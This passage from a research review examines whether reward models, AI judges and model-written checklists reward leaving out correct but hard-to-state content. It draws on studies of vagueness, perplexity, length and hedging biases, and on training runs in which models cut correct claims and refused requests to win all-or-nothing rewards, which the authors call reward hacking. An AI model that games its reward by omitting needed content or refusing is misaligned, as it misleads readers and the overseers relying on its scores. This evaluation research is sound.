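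The table gives the results for the reward models. The last column shows what happened after the researchers retrained them to dislike each feature.

| Feature | Reward models preferred it | People preferred it | Change in miscalibration after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | +4.7 points |
| Vagueness | about 61% | less often | −22.7 points |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −3.4 points |
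| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −17.0 points |
| Sycophancy | slightly less than people did | about 50% | +3.8 points |

For vagueness, miscalibration was above 50%, meaning the reward models disagreed with people on these pairs more often than a coin toss would. The AI graders also chose vague answers more often than people did.

The vague answers weren't short. The instructions were to make them touch on many aspects of the topic without much detail, and to make the specific answers go deeper into one aspect at roughly the same length. On the benefits of exercise, a specific answer is that it "reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk", and a vague one is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." The evaluators may have liked the vague answers more for their breadth than for their lack of detail.

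This result therefore concerns loss of specificity rather than shortening. A reward model with this preference would reward writers for replacing "31% dropped out" with something vaguer, as predicted in the theory section.

The vagueness test has two weaknesses. First, its questions were about research on language processing and needed expert judges, so the researchers judged these pairs themselves. Second, GPT-4o wrote each specific version from the vague one, so it had to supply the details again. If it got some of them wrong, a preference for the vague version would be partly justified.

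#### Where the preference comes from

On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated with winning the comparison at +0.36 when a reward model chose and −0.12 when people chose. The reward model therefore tended to favour features that people mildly disliked.

The training labels explain some of this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. A reward model could turn a slight preference like the second into a stronger one. Vagueness is harder to explain this way, because its correlation with human choices was about the same in the training sample as in the test, so the people who labelled the training data don't seem to have favoured vague answers any more than the test judges did.

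To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. They then trained the models to keep preferring the winner. This clearly helped with vagueness and jargon, but the changes for the other three features are small and could be due to chance. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. So about a thousand extra examples can remove much of a preference for vagueness, if the developer knows to look for it.

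### Predictable text

The early evidence that AI graders favour text with low perplexity comes from models that are long out of date. Low perplexity is the nearest counterpart to ease of reading in people.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, compared GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with those of human experts on criteria including relevance, meaning how well a summary selects its content. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for relevance had an average perplexity of 5.5, and those it rated 2 had 7.5, where lower perplexity means more predictable text. The experts also rated more predictable summaries higher, but the difference was less than half as large, with averages of 6.3 and 7.1. The perplexities came from an older GPT-3 model, so they only approximate how predictable the summaries were to GPT-4.

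*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) used perplexity to explain why graders favour their own writing. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they tested the explanation on open models. Most of these favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and by about as much whether or not they had written the answers. That suggests they were responding to familiar text rather than to authorship.

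#### Judges and their model families

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar preference between related models. They used four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). Each family judged answers from all four, but no model judged its own.

A judge may often pick its own family's answers because they are better, so the researchers compared different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. All four families received more support from their own judge than from the others, by an average of 6.7 points. The result barely changed when the researchers controlled for answer quality, length and similarity of style, or when they added human verdicts for a subset of the pairs.

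On average, the judges gave tokens (words or parts of words) about twice the probability in text from their own family as in other text. When Awuni and colleagues added this measure of predictability to their statistical model, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They warn that this doesn't mean predictability causes 61% of the effect. In this kind of model, adding a variable can change another's coefficient for purely mathematical reasons, and good writing may be both easier to predict and better liked.

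The judges were also unreliable in a more basic way. Swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55% of pairs.

#### Preferences that perplexity doesn't explain

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave judges one correct and one incorrect answer to a question, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. When the question was in English, most judges tended to prefer the English answer, whether or not it was correct. English is usually easier for models to predict, so perplexity seemed a natural explanation.

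Differences in perplexity only partly explained the judges' preferences between languages. The correlation between the two was only about −0.3 to −0.4, or 9% to 16% of the variation. Judges still favoured some languages when the difference in perplexity was the same, and the unexplained part was largest for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

Reward models show a weaker link with familiar style. *One Bias After Another* measured how predictable each answer was to one language model compared with a panel of others, then correlated that with the answer's reward. The correlation had an average magnitude of about 0.1, though for some models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. Because the measure subtracts the panel's typical result, it reflects a particular model's style and can't show whether reward models favour predictable text in general.

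#### A cause or a sign of quality

Predictability could raise an answer's score directly, or predictable answers could deserve higher scores because they tend to be clearer and more correct. Separating these effects requires pairs of answers that are equal in quality but differ in predictability, and such pairs are hard to make.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes an attempt to vary the predictability of very short stories by a single model. Asking the model for less predictable stories didn't work. The methods that did lower predictability damaged the stories so much that they failed a quality check, in which raters who didn't know how each story was made preferred the more predictable one in six of eight pairs. The researchers stopped there, before showing any pairs to AI judges. Eight pairs is a tiny sample, but the failure is a reason to doubt that the correlations in the other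 studies reflect bias alone.

Even if predictability does raise scores, it would probably help the thin summary only slightly. As an illustration, suppose the first sentence of the drug trial summary has an average log-probability of −1.38 per token, the figure Awuni and colleagues found for text from other families, and the dropout sentence is equally long and averages −2. Removing the dropout sentence raises the summary's average by 0.31. The gap between families was 0.69 and came with a lift of 6.7 points. If predictability caused that entire lift and its effect were proportional, the thin summary would gain about 3 points, winning 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. Modest credit for the missing information would outweigh that gain.

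### Long answers

Evaluators' bias towards long answers is the best-known evidence against the idea that they reward omission, but this bias has become less uniform. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words and a verbose correct one of about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

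| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when they were about equally long, and it succeeded with verbose answers because it preferred length. The four newer models have the opposite fault of preferring short answers. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

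That matters for omission because the verbose answers were written to explain every step in more detail, so they contained more than padding. The AllenAI model ranked them below a wrong answer 44% of the time, compared with 19% for the concise ones. Much of the extra explanation was probably unnecessary for school mathematics, so this doesn't prove that the model would penalise a needed caveat. But developers can no longer assume that a reward model's preference for longer answers will protect such caveats.

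AI graders also vary in how much they favour long answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for verbose answers among 21 graders on MT-Bench. The largest measured bias was about 0.01, and 17 of the graders were below 0.005. The paper cautions that these results come from only one set of instructions and one way of measuring length bias.

### Invented details and admitted doubt

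Reward models can favour answers with invented details, so they do not always prefer vague ones. Wang and colleagues tested Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, on pairs of answers to questions about plausible events that never happened. In each pair, one version contained specific false details about the event. That version scored 2.52 higher on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used as a stand-in for human judgment, preferred the invented details in only about 16% of pairs.

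A reward model can't check claims against a source, so it may detect few false claims of this kind, which would encourage fabrication more than omission. The two studies used different reward models and very different questions, so this finding doesn't contradict the vagueness result, but neither result describes reward models in general.

Reward models also penalise expressions of doubt. *One Bias After Another* added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers on four sets of questions. When only the correct answer carried this hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the older DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model.

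Preferring a confident correct answer is reasonable, but the same models usually preferred the confident version of a wrong answer too. The three Skywork models favoured the hedged version in only 1% to 24% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. The one clear exception was the AllenAI model, which favoured the hedged version 63% of the time on one set of questions.

Removing a useful warning from a wrong answer usually raised its score, which is closer to a preference for omission than any result in the deletion tests. But the warning was a stock phrase and the questions didn't ask for a statement of confidence, so removing it doesn't quite count as omitting required content.

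The penalty also removes a good option for an unsure writer. Someone who is 60% sure of the dropout figure could give it with a caveat, which serves the reader better than stating it as certain or leaving it out. If the caveat lowers the score, the writer has to choose between the other two.

### Answers with parts cut off

Another way to find out what evaluators reward is to remove part of their input. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models that predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. They removed the question, the first or last half of the solution, or everything except the final answer, and measured how much the score changed.

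Removing the question generally changed the scores least, and removing all the reasoning changed them most. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models' scores depend more on whether a solution is coherent than on whether it solves the problem. If so, solutions with missing steps should score lower, which would count against a preference for omission. But the researchers recorded only the size of each change, not its direction, so the result doesn't establish that incomplete solutions scored lower.

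They also had the reward models pick the best of 16 solutions. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions across four sets of problems, for a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

| What the reward model saw | Accuracy of its choices |
|---|---|
| Question and full solutions | 67.4% |
| Full solutions without the question | 67.2% |
| Question and second half of each solution | 66.4% |
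| Question and first half of each solution | 64.5% |
| Full solutions with the wrong question | 64.7% |
| No selection | 64.4% |

Selecting among solutions without their endings barely improved the model's results, which is unsurprising because the endings contain the final answers. The researchers shortened all 16 solutions in the same way, so this test never compared a complete solution with an incomplete one.

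The second row is more worrying, because whether something is an omission depends on what the task required, and this model chose nearly as well without seeing the task. An evaluator that mostly checks for internal consistency would find nothing wrong with the thin summary. Testing on mathematics may exaggerate this weakness, because a solution often restates enough of the question that the model can do without it. Removing the question reduced accuracy more when a weaker model wrote the solutions, from 35.2% to 32.2% for one reward model.

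#### Training on half an answer

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on only the beginning of each answer but kept the human or AI labels for the whole answers. On one dataset, accuracy on RewardBench was 75.9% with full answers, 75.9% with the first half and 76.4% with the first 40%, but fell to 69.9% with the first quarter. On another dataset, training on the first half raised accuracy from 66.0% to 72.2%.

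So most of what these reward models learned from the labels was available early in the answers. Caveats, like the dropout sentence, often come late. If the second halves of answers add little to training, a reward model may have little chance to learn which late details matter.

But the experiment doesn't show that a finished reward model ignores the end of an answer. A good opening often predicts a good ending, and many comparisons are easy to settle early. In one example, the question is whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, and each answer settles it in the first sentence. The reward models also started from a small model with about 2 billion parameters. A fairer test for omission would use pairs with identical openings, where only one answer includes a caveat at the end.

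### Filler in place of content

A preference for long answers protects the dropout sentence only if the writer has no easier way to add length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes work in which GPT-4 graders preferred long answers even when they were wrong. It also reviews evidence that models often use more words than they need, that this is associated with uncertainty, and that the padded answers are often less accurate. Models may therefore pad most when they lack the content the reader needs.

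The earlier formula shows how filler can push out a difficult fact. Suppose a writer has room for one more sentence and can give either the dropout figure or a safe remark about how common migraine is. The evaluator credits both equally, at one point. With the illustrative penalties and detection rates from the theory section, the options are worth

dropout figure: 1 − 4.5(1 − p)

safe remark: 1 − 0.4 = 0.6

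where p is the probability that the figure is right and 0.4 is the expected penalty for omitting it. The figure wins only if p is above 0.91. When the alternative was to write nothing, the threshold was 0.69. An evaluator that credits filler can therefore favour long answers and still encourage more omission than one that gives filler no credit.

Some graders distinguish filler from content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI graders on two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, the longer answer had added filler. Three graders, including a Llama model, preferred the longer answer, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and a Claude model leaned towards the shorter answer (−0.12). In the second, the shorter answer was a truncated version of a complete one. All five graders preferred the complete answer, with accuracies between 88% and 100%.

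The results for GPT-4o and Claude are more informative, because length bias can't explain why they chose the complete answers. They are good evidence against a general preference for omission, at least when the gaps are large and visible. Unlike the thin summary, though, a truncated answer may look unfinished.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies removed only correct, difficult content while keeping length and style the same. The vagueness test kept length nearly the same, but it changed breadth as well as detail. The truncation pairs removed real content but also shortened the answer. The clinical-note tests removed single facts, but the graders were looking for faults, and the researchers didn't choose the facts for their difficulty.

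For the drug trial, the experiment could replace the dropout sentence with one that is true, equally long and much less important:

> Patients recorded their headaches in a daily diary, and staff at each hospital collected the diaries every month.

Experts would first have to confirm that the dropout figures are correct and that a good summary needs them. Reward models and AI graders would then score both versions without instructions to look for gaps. If the version with the diary won clearly more than half the comparisons over many such pairs, that would be evidence that these evaluators prefer omission.

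Two further comparisons would help explain a preference for the diary. Researchers could test whether difficulty matters by replacing an equally important fact that is easy to state. They could also choose replacement sentences with the same perplexity as the originals, and if the preference then disappeared, predictability would be the likely cause. Matching sentences may be easier than rewriting whole stories to be less predictable, because researchers can write many true but minor sentences and keep those with the right perplexity.

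## Checklists and answer keys written by language models

With a checklist, a grader can answer narrow questions one at a time instead of the broader question of whether anything is missing. Graders of clinical notes did better with such a list. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends checklists that draw on expert knowledge, cover completeness as well as accuracy, and contain items that a grader can assess on their own.

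A checklist moves the job of noticing omissions from the grader to the checklist's author, which is often another language model. If the author leaves something out, the grader has no reason to check for it.

### What a missing item does to the score

Suppose experts agree that a summary of the drug trial needs ten items:

1. the number of patients
2. the length of the trial
3. the patients' condition
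4. the random assignment
5. the comparison with placebo
6. the benefit of 2.1 days
7. the fact that this benefit applies to patients who finished
8. the dropout on the drug
9. the dropout on placebo
10. the nausea

A language model writes a key that lists only the first seven. The thin summary covers all seven if its writer adds the word "randomised". With equal weights, the results are

score = 7/7 = 100%

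true coverage = 7/10 = 70%

A second summary gives both dropout figures and the nausea but omits the number of patients and the length of the trial. It covers eight of the ten items but only five of the seven in the key, so it scores 71%. The evaluator scores the less complete summary 29 points higher.

Weighting the items doesn't help when the checklist leaves one out. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives critical items 5 points, major ones 3 and minor ones 1, but if the dropout isn't on the list, an answer gets no points for mentioning it, however much it matters.

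A penalty for errors then gives writers a reason to leave out the dropout. An unlisted claim earns no points if included and loses none if omitted, so in the notation of the theory section, stating it changes the expected score by −c · d_c(1 − p). With the illustrative values c = 4 and d_c = 0.9, a writer who is 85% sure of the figure expects to lose 0.54 points by including it, and a writer who is certain of it expects no gain or loss.

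### Judging items and writing the list

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that can judge individual answers can also write out the full set of correct ones. In the cleanest test, a model received 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". Without reasoning first, it either judged the words one at a time or listed all that fit. A program computed the correct answers. The table gives F1 for four sizes of Qwen2.5.

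| Model size (parameters) | Judging each word | Listing the words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 14 billion | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 72 billion | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Larger models wrote better lists, but the gap didn't close. The models did understand the rules. When the three smaller ones wrote each rule as a short program, the programs scored an F1 of at least 0.98 on the words.

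This test shows that the lists were inaccurate, which is slightly different from being incomplete. In a follow-up with the 7-billion-parameter model, the correct lists averaged 4.9 words, while the model's averaged 5.5 to 8.5, depending on the version and the prompt. The model left out some words that fit and included others that didn't.

Chen and colleagues also had models write tests for 164 programming problems, then ran the tests on 2,464 programs already sorted into correct and incorrect. The Qwen models were good at judging single programs, with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90. Their tests rejected at least 94% of the incorrect programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. For one model examined more closely, 70% of the test suites ran properly but rejected even the reference solution, because the model had got an expected result wrong or invented a requirement.

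A checklist lists required content, so if it misses an item, a writer can leave that content out and the grader will still accept the thinner work. A gap in an answer key doesn't directly reward omission. The key lists acceptable answers, any one of which is enough, so a missing answer causes the grader to reject good work.

### Reviewing the list

An obvious remedy is to check the list. Chen and colleagues took 240 answer keys of synonyms and either added two wrong words or removed two right ones. Models then reviewed the keys and could add or remove entries. The 7-billion-parameter model caught 71% of the wrong words and restored 10% of the missing ones. The 14-billion-parameter model caught 86% and restored 15%. Both models caught wrong words at about six or seven times the rate at which they restored missing ones.

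The 72-billion-parameter model restored 38% of the missing words, but mostly because it proposed more additions overall. It proposed 5.5 unneeded additions for each key that was already correct, compared with about 1.1 for the smaller models.

A reviewer can restore a missing entry only by thinking of it, which the key's author failed to do. Seeing all the candidates should make this easier, so the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.1 and the 15-word lists. GPT-5.1 removed 94% of the planted wrong entries and restored 64% of the missing words, but it also removed something from 64% of the correct keys and added something to 54%. Subtracting these false alarms leaves a detection rate of 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 points could be chance.

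Human quality control can have the same weakness. For *PRBench* (2025), a set of finance and law questions, a second expert marked each finished criterion "agree" or "disagree", and the experts agreed on 93.9% of the criteria. This is good evidence that the listed ones are valid, but it can't show which criteria the first expert forgot.

Chen and colleagues also report records from a service that used ten language models to write school test questions. Of the 43,227 questions scored, 2,586 needed a written answer key and failed. A commercial evaluator attributed 316 of these failures to answers missing from the key and 33 to wrong answers in it, a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. That ratio rests on 349 key errors, and the evaluator was unreliable, repeating its verdict only 25% of the time when it regraded failed fill-in questions. The researchers treat the result as a sign that omissions were the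 more common error, and that seems right.

### Training on an incomplete key

To measure how much such keys reduce accuracy, Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to name one number that fits a description, such as a number between 20 and 80 that is divisible by 3 or 5. One group of runs used a complete key as the reward, and the other used a key written by the 14-billion-parameter model, which contained 93% of the right answers. Accuracy was 97.2% with the complete key and 95.3% with the model-written key. The 1.9-point difference is small, but accuracy was higher with the complete key in all six pairs of runs.

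On a synonym task, where the model-written key contained only 51% of the reference answers, the difference was 18.5 points. That figure probably exaggerates the harm, because the researchers scored both groups against the dictionary used to reward the better group, and counted valid synonyms missing from it as wrong.

They had also predicted that training would make correct answers outside the key rarer, but such answers made up 11% of the correct ones before training and 12% after. Each task called for a single number or word, so the tasks couldn't show whether a faulty checklist makes a long report less thorough.

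### When the gap closes

Letting the models reason nearly eliminated the problem for word lists. GPT-5.1's F1 for listing rose from 0.67 to 0.98, matching its F1 for judging, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 0.88 to 0.96. A model that reasons can apply the rule to each word before it answers. With programming tests, reasoning reduced the gap for Opus from 0.27 to 0.10 but didn't help GPT-5.1. Since current models usually reason, the results without reasoning overstate the problem for sets that follow a simple rule, but the facts that a summary of a drug trial needs don't follow such a rule.

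Self-checking was less useful. Chen and colleagues had models write ten lists, pool them and filter the result, but the final list wasn't reliably better than a single list. The pools contained at most 55% of the right answers, so no filter could have recovered the rest.

Checking test suites against programs known to be correct worked better. Discarding every suite that rejected such a program cut false rejections from well over half to about 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the suites remained. Many of the discarded suites could be repaired. Replacing wrong expected results with the output of a correct program raised the usable share of one model's suites from 21% to 69%, and those suites still caught 95% of incorrect programs.

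An answer known to be thin tests a checklist better than one known to be good, because an excellent summary passes even an incomplete list. If the thin summary of the drug trial scores 100%, the checklist is missing something.

Tkachenko and colleagues automate a similar idea, called completeness probing. One model writes an answer that satisfies every item on a checklist. A second model, which sees the task and the answer but not the checklist, identifies what a good answer would still need, and those points become new items. Across several benchmarks, the full method's scores agreed 9% better with scores from expert checklists than the best rival method's did. That figure doesn't show how much the probing contributed, and the second model still has to identify any gaps without help.

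### Checklists by models and by experts

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared checklists written by models with ones written by people on 1,147 pairs of answers. They chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or looked more polished. The table shows how often three graders picked the better answer.

| Grader | No checklist | Its own checklist | Human checklist |
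|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Five automatic methods of writing checklists recovered only 26% to 54% of the items in human-written ones, and sampling more checklists didn't improve accuracy. The missing items seem to matter, because Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 85% with eight human-written items to 75% with two.

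In one example, a user asked for code to convert every SQL query into another format. The human checklist required the answer to say that covering "all cases" was unrealistic and to state which cases it handled. The model's checklist didn't require this caveat, which is much like the dropout sentence, and required particular software tools instead. It favoured a partial converter presented as complete over an answer that stated its limits.

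A poor checklist can be worse than none. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), simple model-written checklists lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark from 55.6% to 42.9%, though GPT-4o is now an old model.

#### Finding items and choosing them

Newer models can generate far more of the experts' items when they have the source documents. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) used GPT-5.6 to write criteria for four business due-diligence tasks, each with 58 to 73 expert criteria. A single request recovered about 78% of the expert criteria. Searching the documents in several ways, such as by contract provision and by company or person, raised this to about 87%. Each new way of searching added 6 to 10 points, while generating more criteria in the same way added at most 1.5 points.

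The combined lists had 336 to 478 items, too many for most purposes. When the researchers used an automatic method to cut them to 60 items without consulting the experts' list, coverage fell to 35%. A well-chosen 60 would have kept everything the long lists covered. The method selected items that resembled many others, so it probably kept near-duplicates and dropped unusual items, and a better method might lose much less coverage. No human checked GPT-5.6's judgments of which items matched.

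In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had a model edit its answers to 105 health questions to pass every item on a model-written checklist, then rescored them with a checklist from medical experts. This tests whether satisfying the model's checklist makes an answer better by the experts' standards, which matching items doesn't show. The expert score didn't improve with checklists by Qwen3.8-27B and improved only slightly with those by Claude Opus 5. However, edits that made answers fail the model's checklist lowered the expert score substantially.

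Developers can therefore use these checklists to detect when answers are getting worse, but the checklists are poor targets for improving answers. A writer who optimises for a checklist may add little of what the experts wanted.

#### Experts leave things out too

Skalnes and colleagues found the same pattern in reverse, as editing answers to pass the expert checklist barely raised their scores on the model-written checklists. Each list therefore contained items that the other lacked. Some of the models' extra items may be unimportant, but experts also omit things on purpose. Zhang and colleagues had annotators write 2 to 10 essential items, and a senior reviewer kept only those on which the annotators agreed. Some model-written items that matched nothing on the human list may therefore have been reasonable.

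*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives indirect evidence that gaps in checklists matter. Its method compares pairs of answers during training to find new criteria, which it adds to human-written checklists. This improved results by up to 8 points over human checklists alone. Part of the gain may come from catching faults that only appear during training, which no expert could have listed beforehand.

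### Measuring coverage against a source

A grader can also compare an answer with source documents, without a prepared checklist. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, tried three ways of doing this with five open models:

- **Atomic facts.** A model splits the answer and the sources into short statements, then checks which source statements follow from the answer.
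- **Questions and answers.** A model writes questions about the content, answers them from each text and compares the results.
- **Asking directly.** A model reads the question, the sources and the answer, then lists the facts covered and the facts missing.

Each method scores an answer by its recall. The researchers tested the scores on questions whose sources contradicted each other, and they knew which sources each answer reflected. Asking directly did surprisingly well. Its best version gave scores consistent with the known labels 85% of the time, compared with 81% for the best question-and-answer version. Splitting texts into atomic facts was the least reliable method, probably because the model compared statements without their context. It was also slow, since an answer with 10 statements and sources with 40 would need 2,360 comparisons.

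Asking directly depended more on the choice of model, with a standard deviation across models of 0.044, against 0.009 for questions and answers. Irrelevant material in longer sources also seemed to interfere with it. The two methods' scores aren't interchangeable. On 500 questions from Reddit, the same model's answers averaged 0.83 when the grader asked directly and 0.71 with questions and answers.

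The direct method made the model list individual facts before any score was computed, while the ordinary clinical-note graders gave only an overall verdict. This difference may explain why the direct method succeeded when telling a clinical-note grader to check completeness barely helped. The gaps in the direct method's tests were probably also easier to see, since an incomplete answer often left out one whole side of a contradiction.

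*LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) found that a single prompt was much less reliable than a step-by-step method for matching an answer to a long list of reference facts. The step-by-step method extracts the facts from the answer, finds the most likely matches for each reference fact, and then checks whether those matches support it. When both used Gemini 1.5 Flash, the step-by-step method had an F1 of 0.86 on one set of questions with list answers, compared with 0.52 for the single prompt. On another set, which averaged over a hundred correct answers per question, the figures were 0.80 and 0.36.

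The single prompt often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to anything in the answer. On the first set of questions, only 36% of the facts it marked as covered were, so it would have hidden many omissions. The step-by-step method raised this to 78%. It did less well on paragraphs about specialist subjects, with an F1 of 0.53 against 0.42. Both methods also take the reference list as given, so even a perfect matcher using the seven-item key for the drug trial would mark the thin summary as complete.

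## Training experiments: what models leave out when a grader sets the reward

Training tests an evaluator more severely than fixed pairs do, because the optimiser makes the model do more of whatever scores higher. A rare behaviour that raises the score can therefore become dominant, even if no researcher thought to test for it.

*Reward Bias Substitution* gives the standard formula for the ideal result of training with a penalty for drifting from the model's starting behaviour:

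final probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(score/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model omits the dropout figures from 10% of its summaries of the drug trial, and those summaries score one point higher than the rest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the summaries without the figures would win 73% of comparisons in a test with fixed pairs. With β = 0.25, training multiplies the odds of omission by e^4, or about 55, so the share of summaries without the figures rises from 10% to 86%.

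A model that says less after training may have learned to withhold claims it would probably have got wrong (*learned caution*) or correct content that the task needs (*learned omission*). Both reduce the number of claims, so counting claims isn't enough to distinguish them.

Most of the experiments below used open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They show what these rewards can do, but not what happened in the training of today's leading models.

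### Rewarding only answers without errors

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues at Peking University and the technology company Xiaomi trained two open models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, to make fewer factual errors. For long answers, the reward was 1 if an AI grader found support for every claim and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 for formatting faults and up to 0.2 for thin content. The content penalty was zero for an answer rich in detail and the full 0.2 for one that was sufficient but had no extra detail.

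That deduction is probably too small to stop models from leaving out detail. In the theory section's all-or-nothing example, a text with twenty claims had an expected score of 0.36 and one with five had 0.77. Deducting the full 0.2 from the shorter text would leave it at 0.57, still well ahead.

The answers got shorter. On FActScore, a test that asks for biographies, the average number of claims fell from 19.7 to 9.6 for MiMo and from 16.6 to 5.2 for Qwen. The share of answers without a single error rose from 1% to 21% for MiMo and from 5% to 44% for Qwen. But this measure counts refusals as correct because they contain no claims. The researchers read the biographies and found that the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the requests and the MiMo models about 20%. Refusals could therefore account for much of the improvement.

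#### Caution on biographies, omission elsewhere

The published averages give a rough estimate of what the models stopped saying. Multiplying the number of claims by the share that were correct gives the number of correct claims per answer. The table shows this calculation for the training version that graded only the final answer.

| Test | Model | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer | Correct claims as a share of the net loss |
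|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | MiMo | 19.7 → 9.6 | 3.8 → 3.1 | 6% |
| Biographies | Qwen | 16.6 → 5.2 | 4.8 → 2.7 | 18% |
| Open factual questions | MiMo | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.4 | 72% |
| Open factual questions | Qwen | 22.6 → 11.2 | 20.3 → 10.8 | 84% |
| Questions about a supplied document | MiMo | 14.2 → 6.2 | 12.1 → 5.9 | 77% |
| Questions about a supplied document | Qwen | 8.5 → 4.5 | 7.1 → 4.2 | 73% |

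On biographies, the models learned to be cautious, and most of the claims they dropped were false. In a version of the training that also graded a summary of the model's reasoning, the number of correct claims in Qwen's biographies rose from 4.8 to 6.1, while the total number of claims fell by half.

On the other tests, most of the lost claims were correct. The questions about a supplied document are the most worrying, because the models were given the facts and more than 83% of their claims were already correct. The models seem to have learned to omit facts, although a claim count doesn't show whether the questions called for the missing ones.

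In the same training, Qwen learned useful caution on short questions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so refusing was better only when the chance of being right was below 10%. On SimpleQA, where Qwen had answered 2.7% of questions correctly, its wrong answers fell from 71% to 5%. On the easier TriviaQA, its wrong answers fell from 66% to 19% and its correct answers rose from 34% to 41%.

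This caution depended on the instructions. In another experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. Without that instruction in the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

#### Trying to restore the detail

Wang and colleagues described the short answers as reward hacking and tried two other ways of encouraging detail. In one, an AI judge compared each answer with one from the untrained model. The judge was supposed to reward the more informative answer and ignore accuracy, but the number of claims barely rose. The researchers suspect that the judge preferred the shorter answers because the longer ones contained so many errors. If so, this is not omission preference, because the longer answers weren't correct.

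The other method rewarded the model for making as many claims as it did before training. This restored length but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods on all three tests of long answers. When the reward depends on the number of claims, the model gets the same credit for inventing a fact as for adding back a missing one.

### Measuring what the answers should have covered

In a follow-up, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave each question a checklist of required and optional points. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash drafted the checklists, and a third model merged them. The coverage score is

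- 0.8 × the share of required points covered, if any are missing
- 0.8 plus up to 0.2 for optional points, if none are missing

The experiments used the same prompts and settings to train Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, changing only the reward. Below, *support* is a reward of 1 point for an answer with no unsupported sentences and 0 otherwise, and *comparison* is a small bonus for beating the original model's answer.

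| Reward | Qwen: fully supported | Qwen: coverage | Llama: fully supported | Llama: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 20.6% | 0.364 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 51.2% | 0.163 |
| Support, number of supported sentences, comparison | 30.8% | 0.418 | 49.6% | 0.223 |
| Support and checklist | 25.8% | 0.480 | 49.9% | 0.457 |
| Support, checklist, comparison | 27.3% | 0.499 | 38.2% | 0.461 |
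| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 14.9% | 0.528 |

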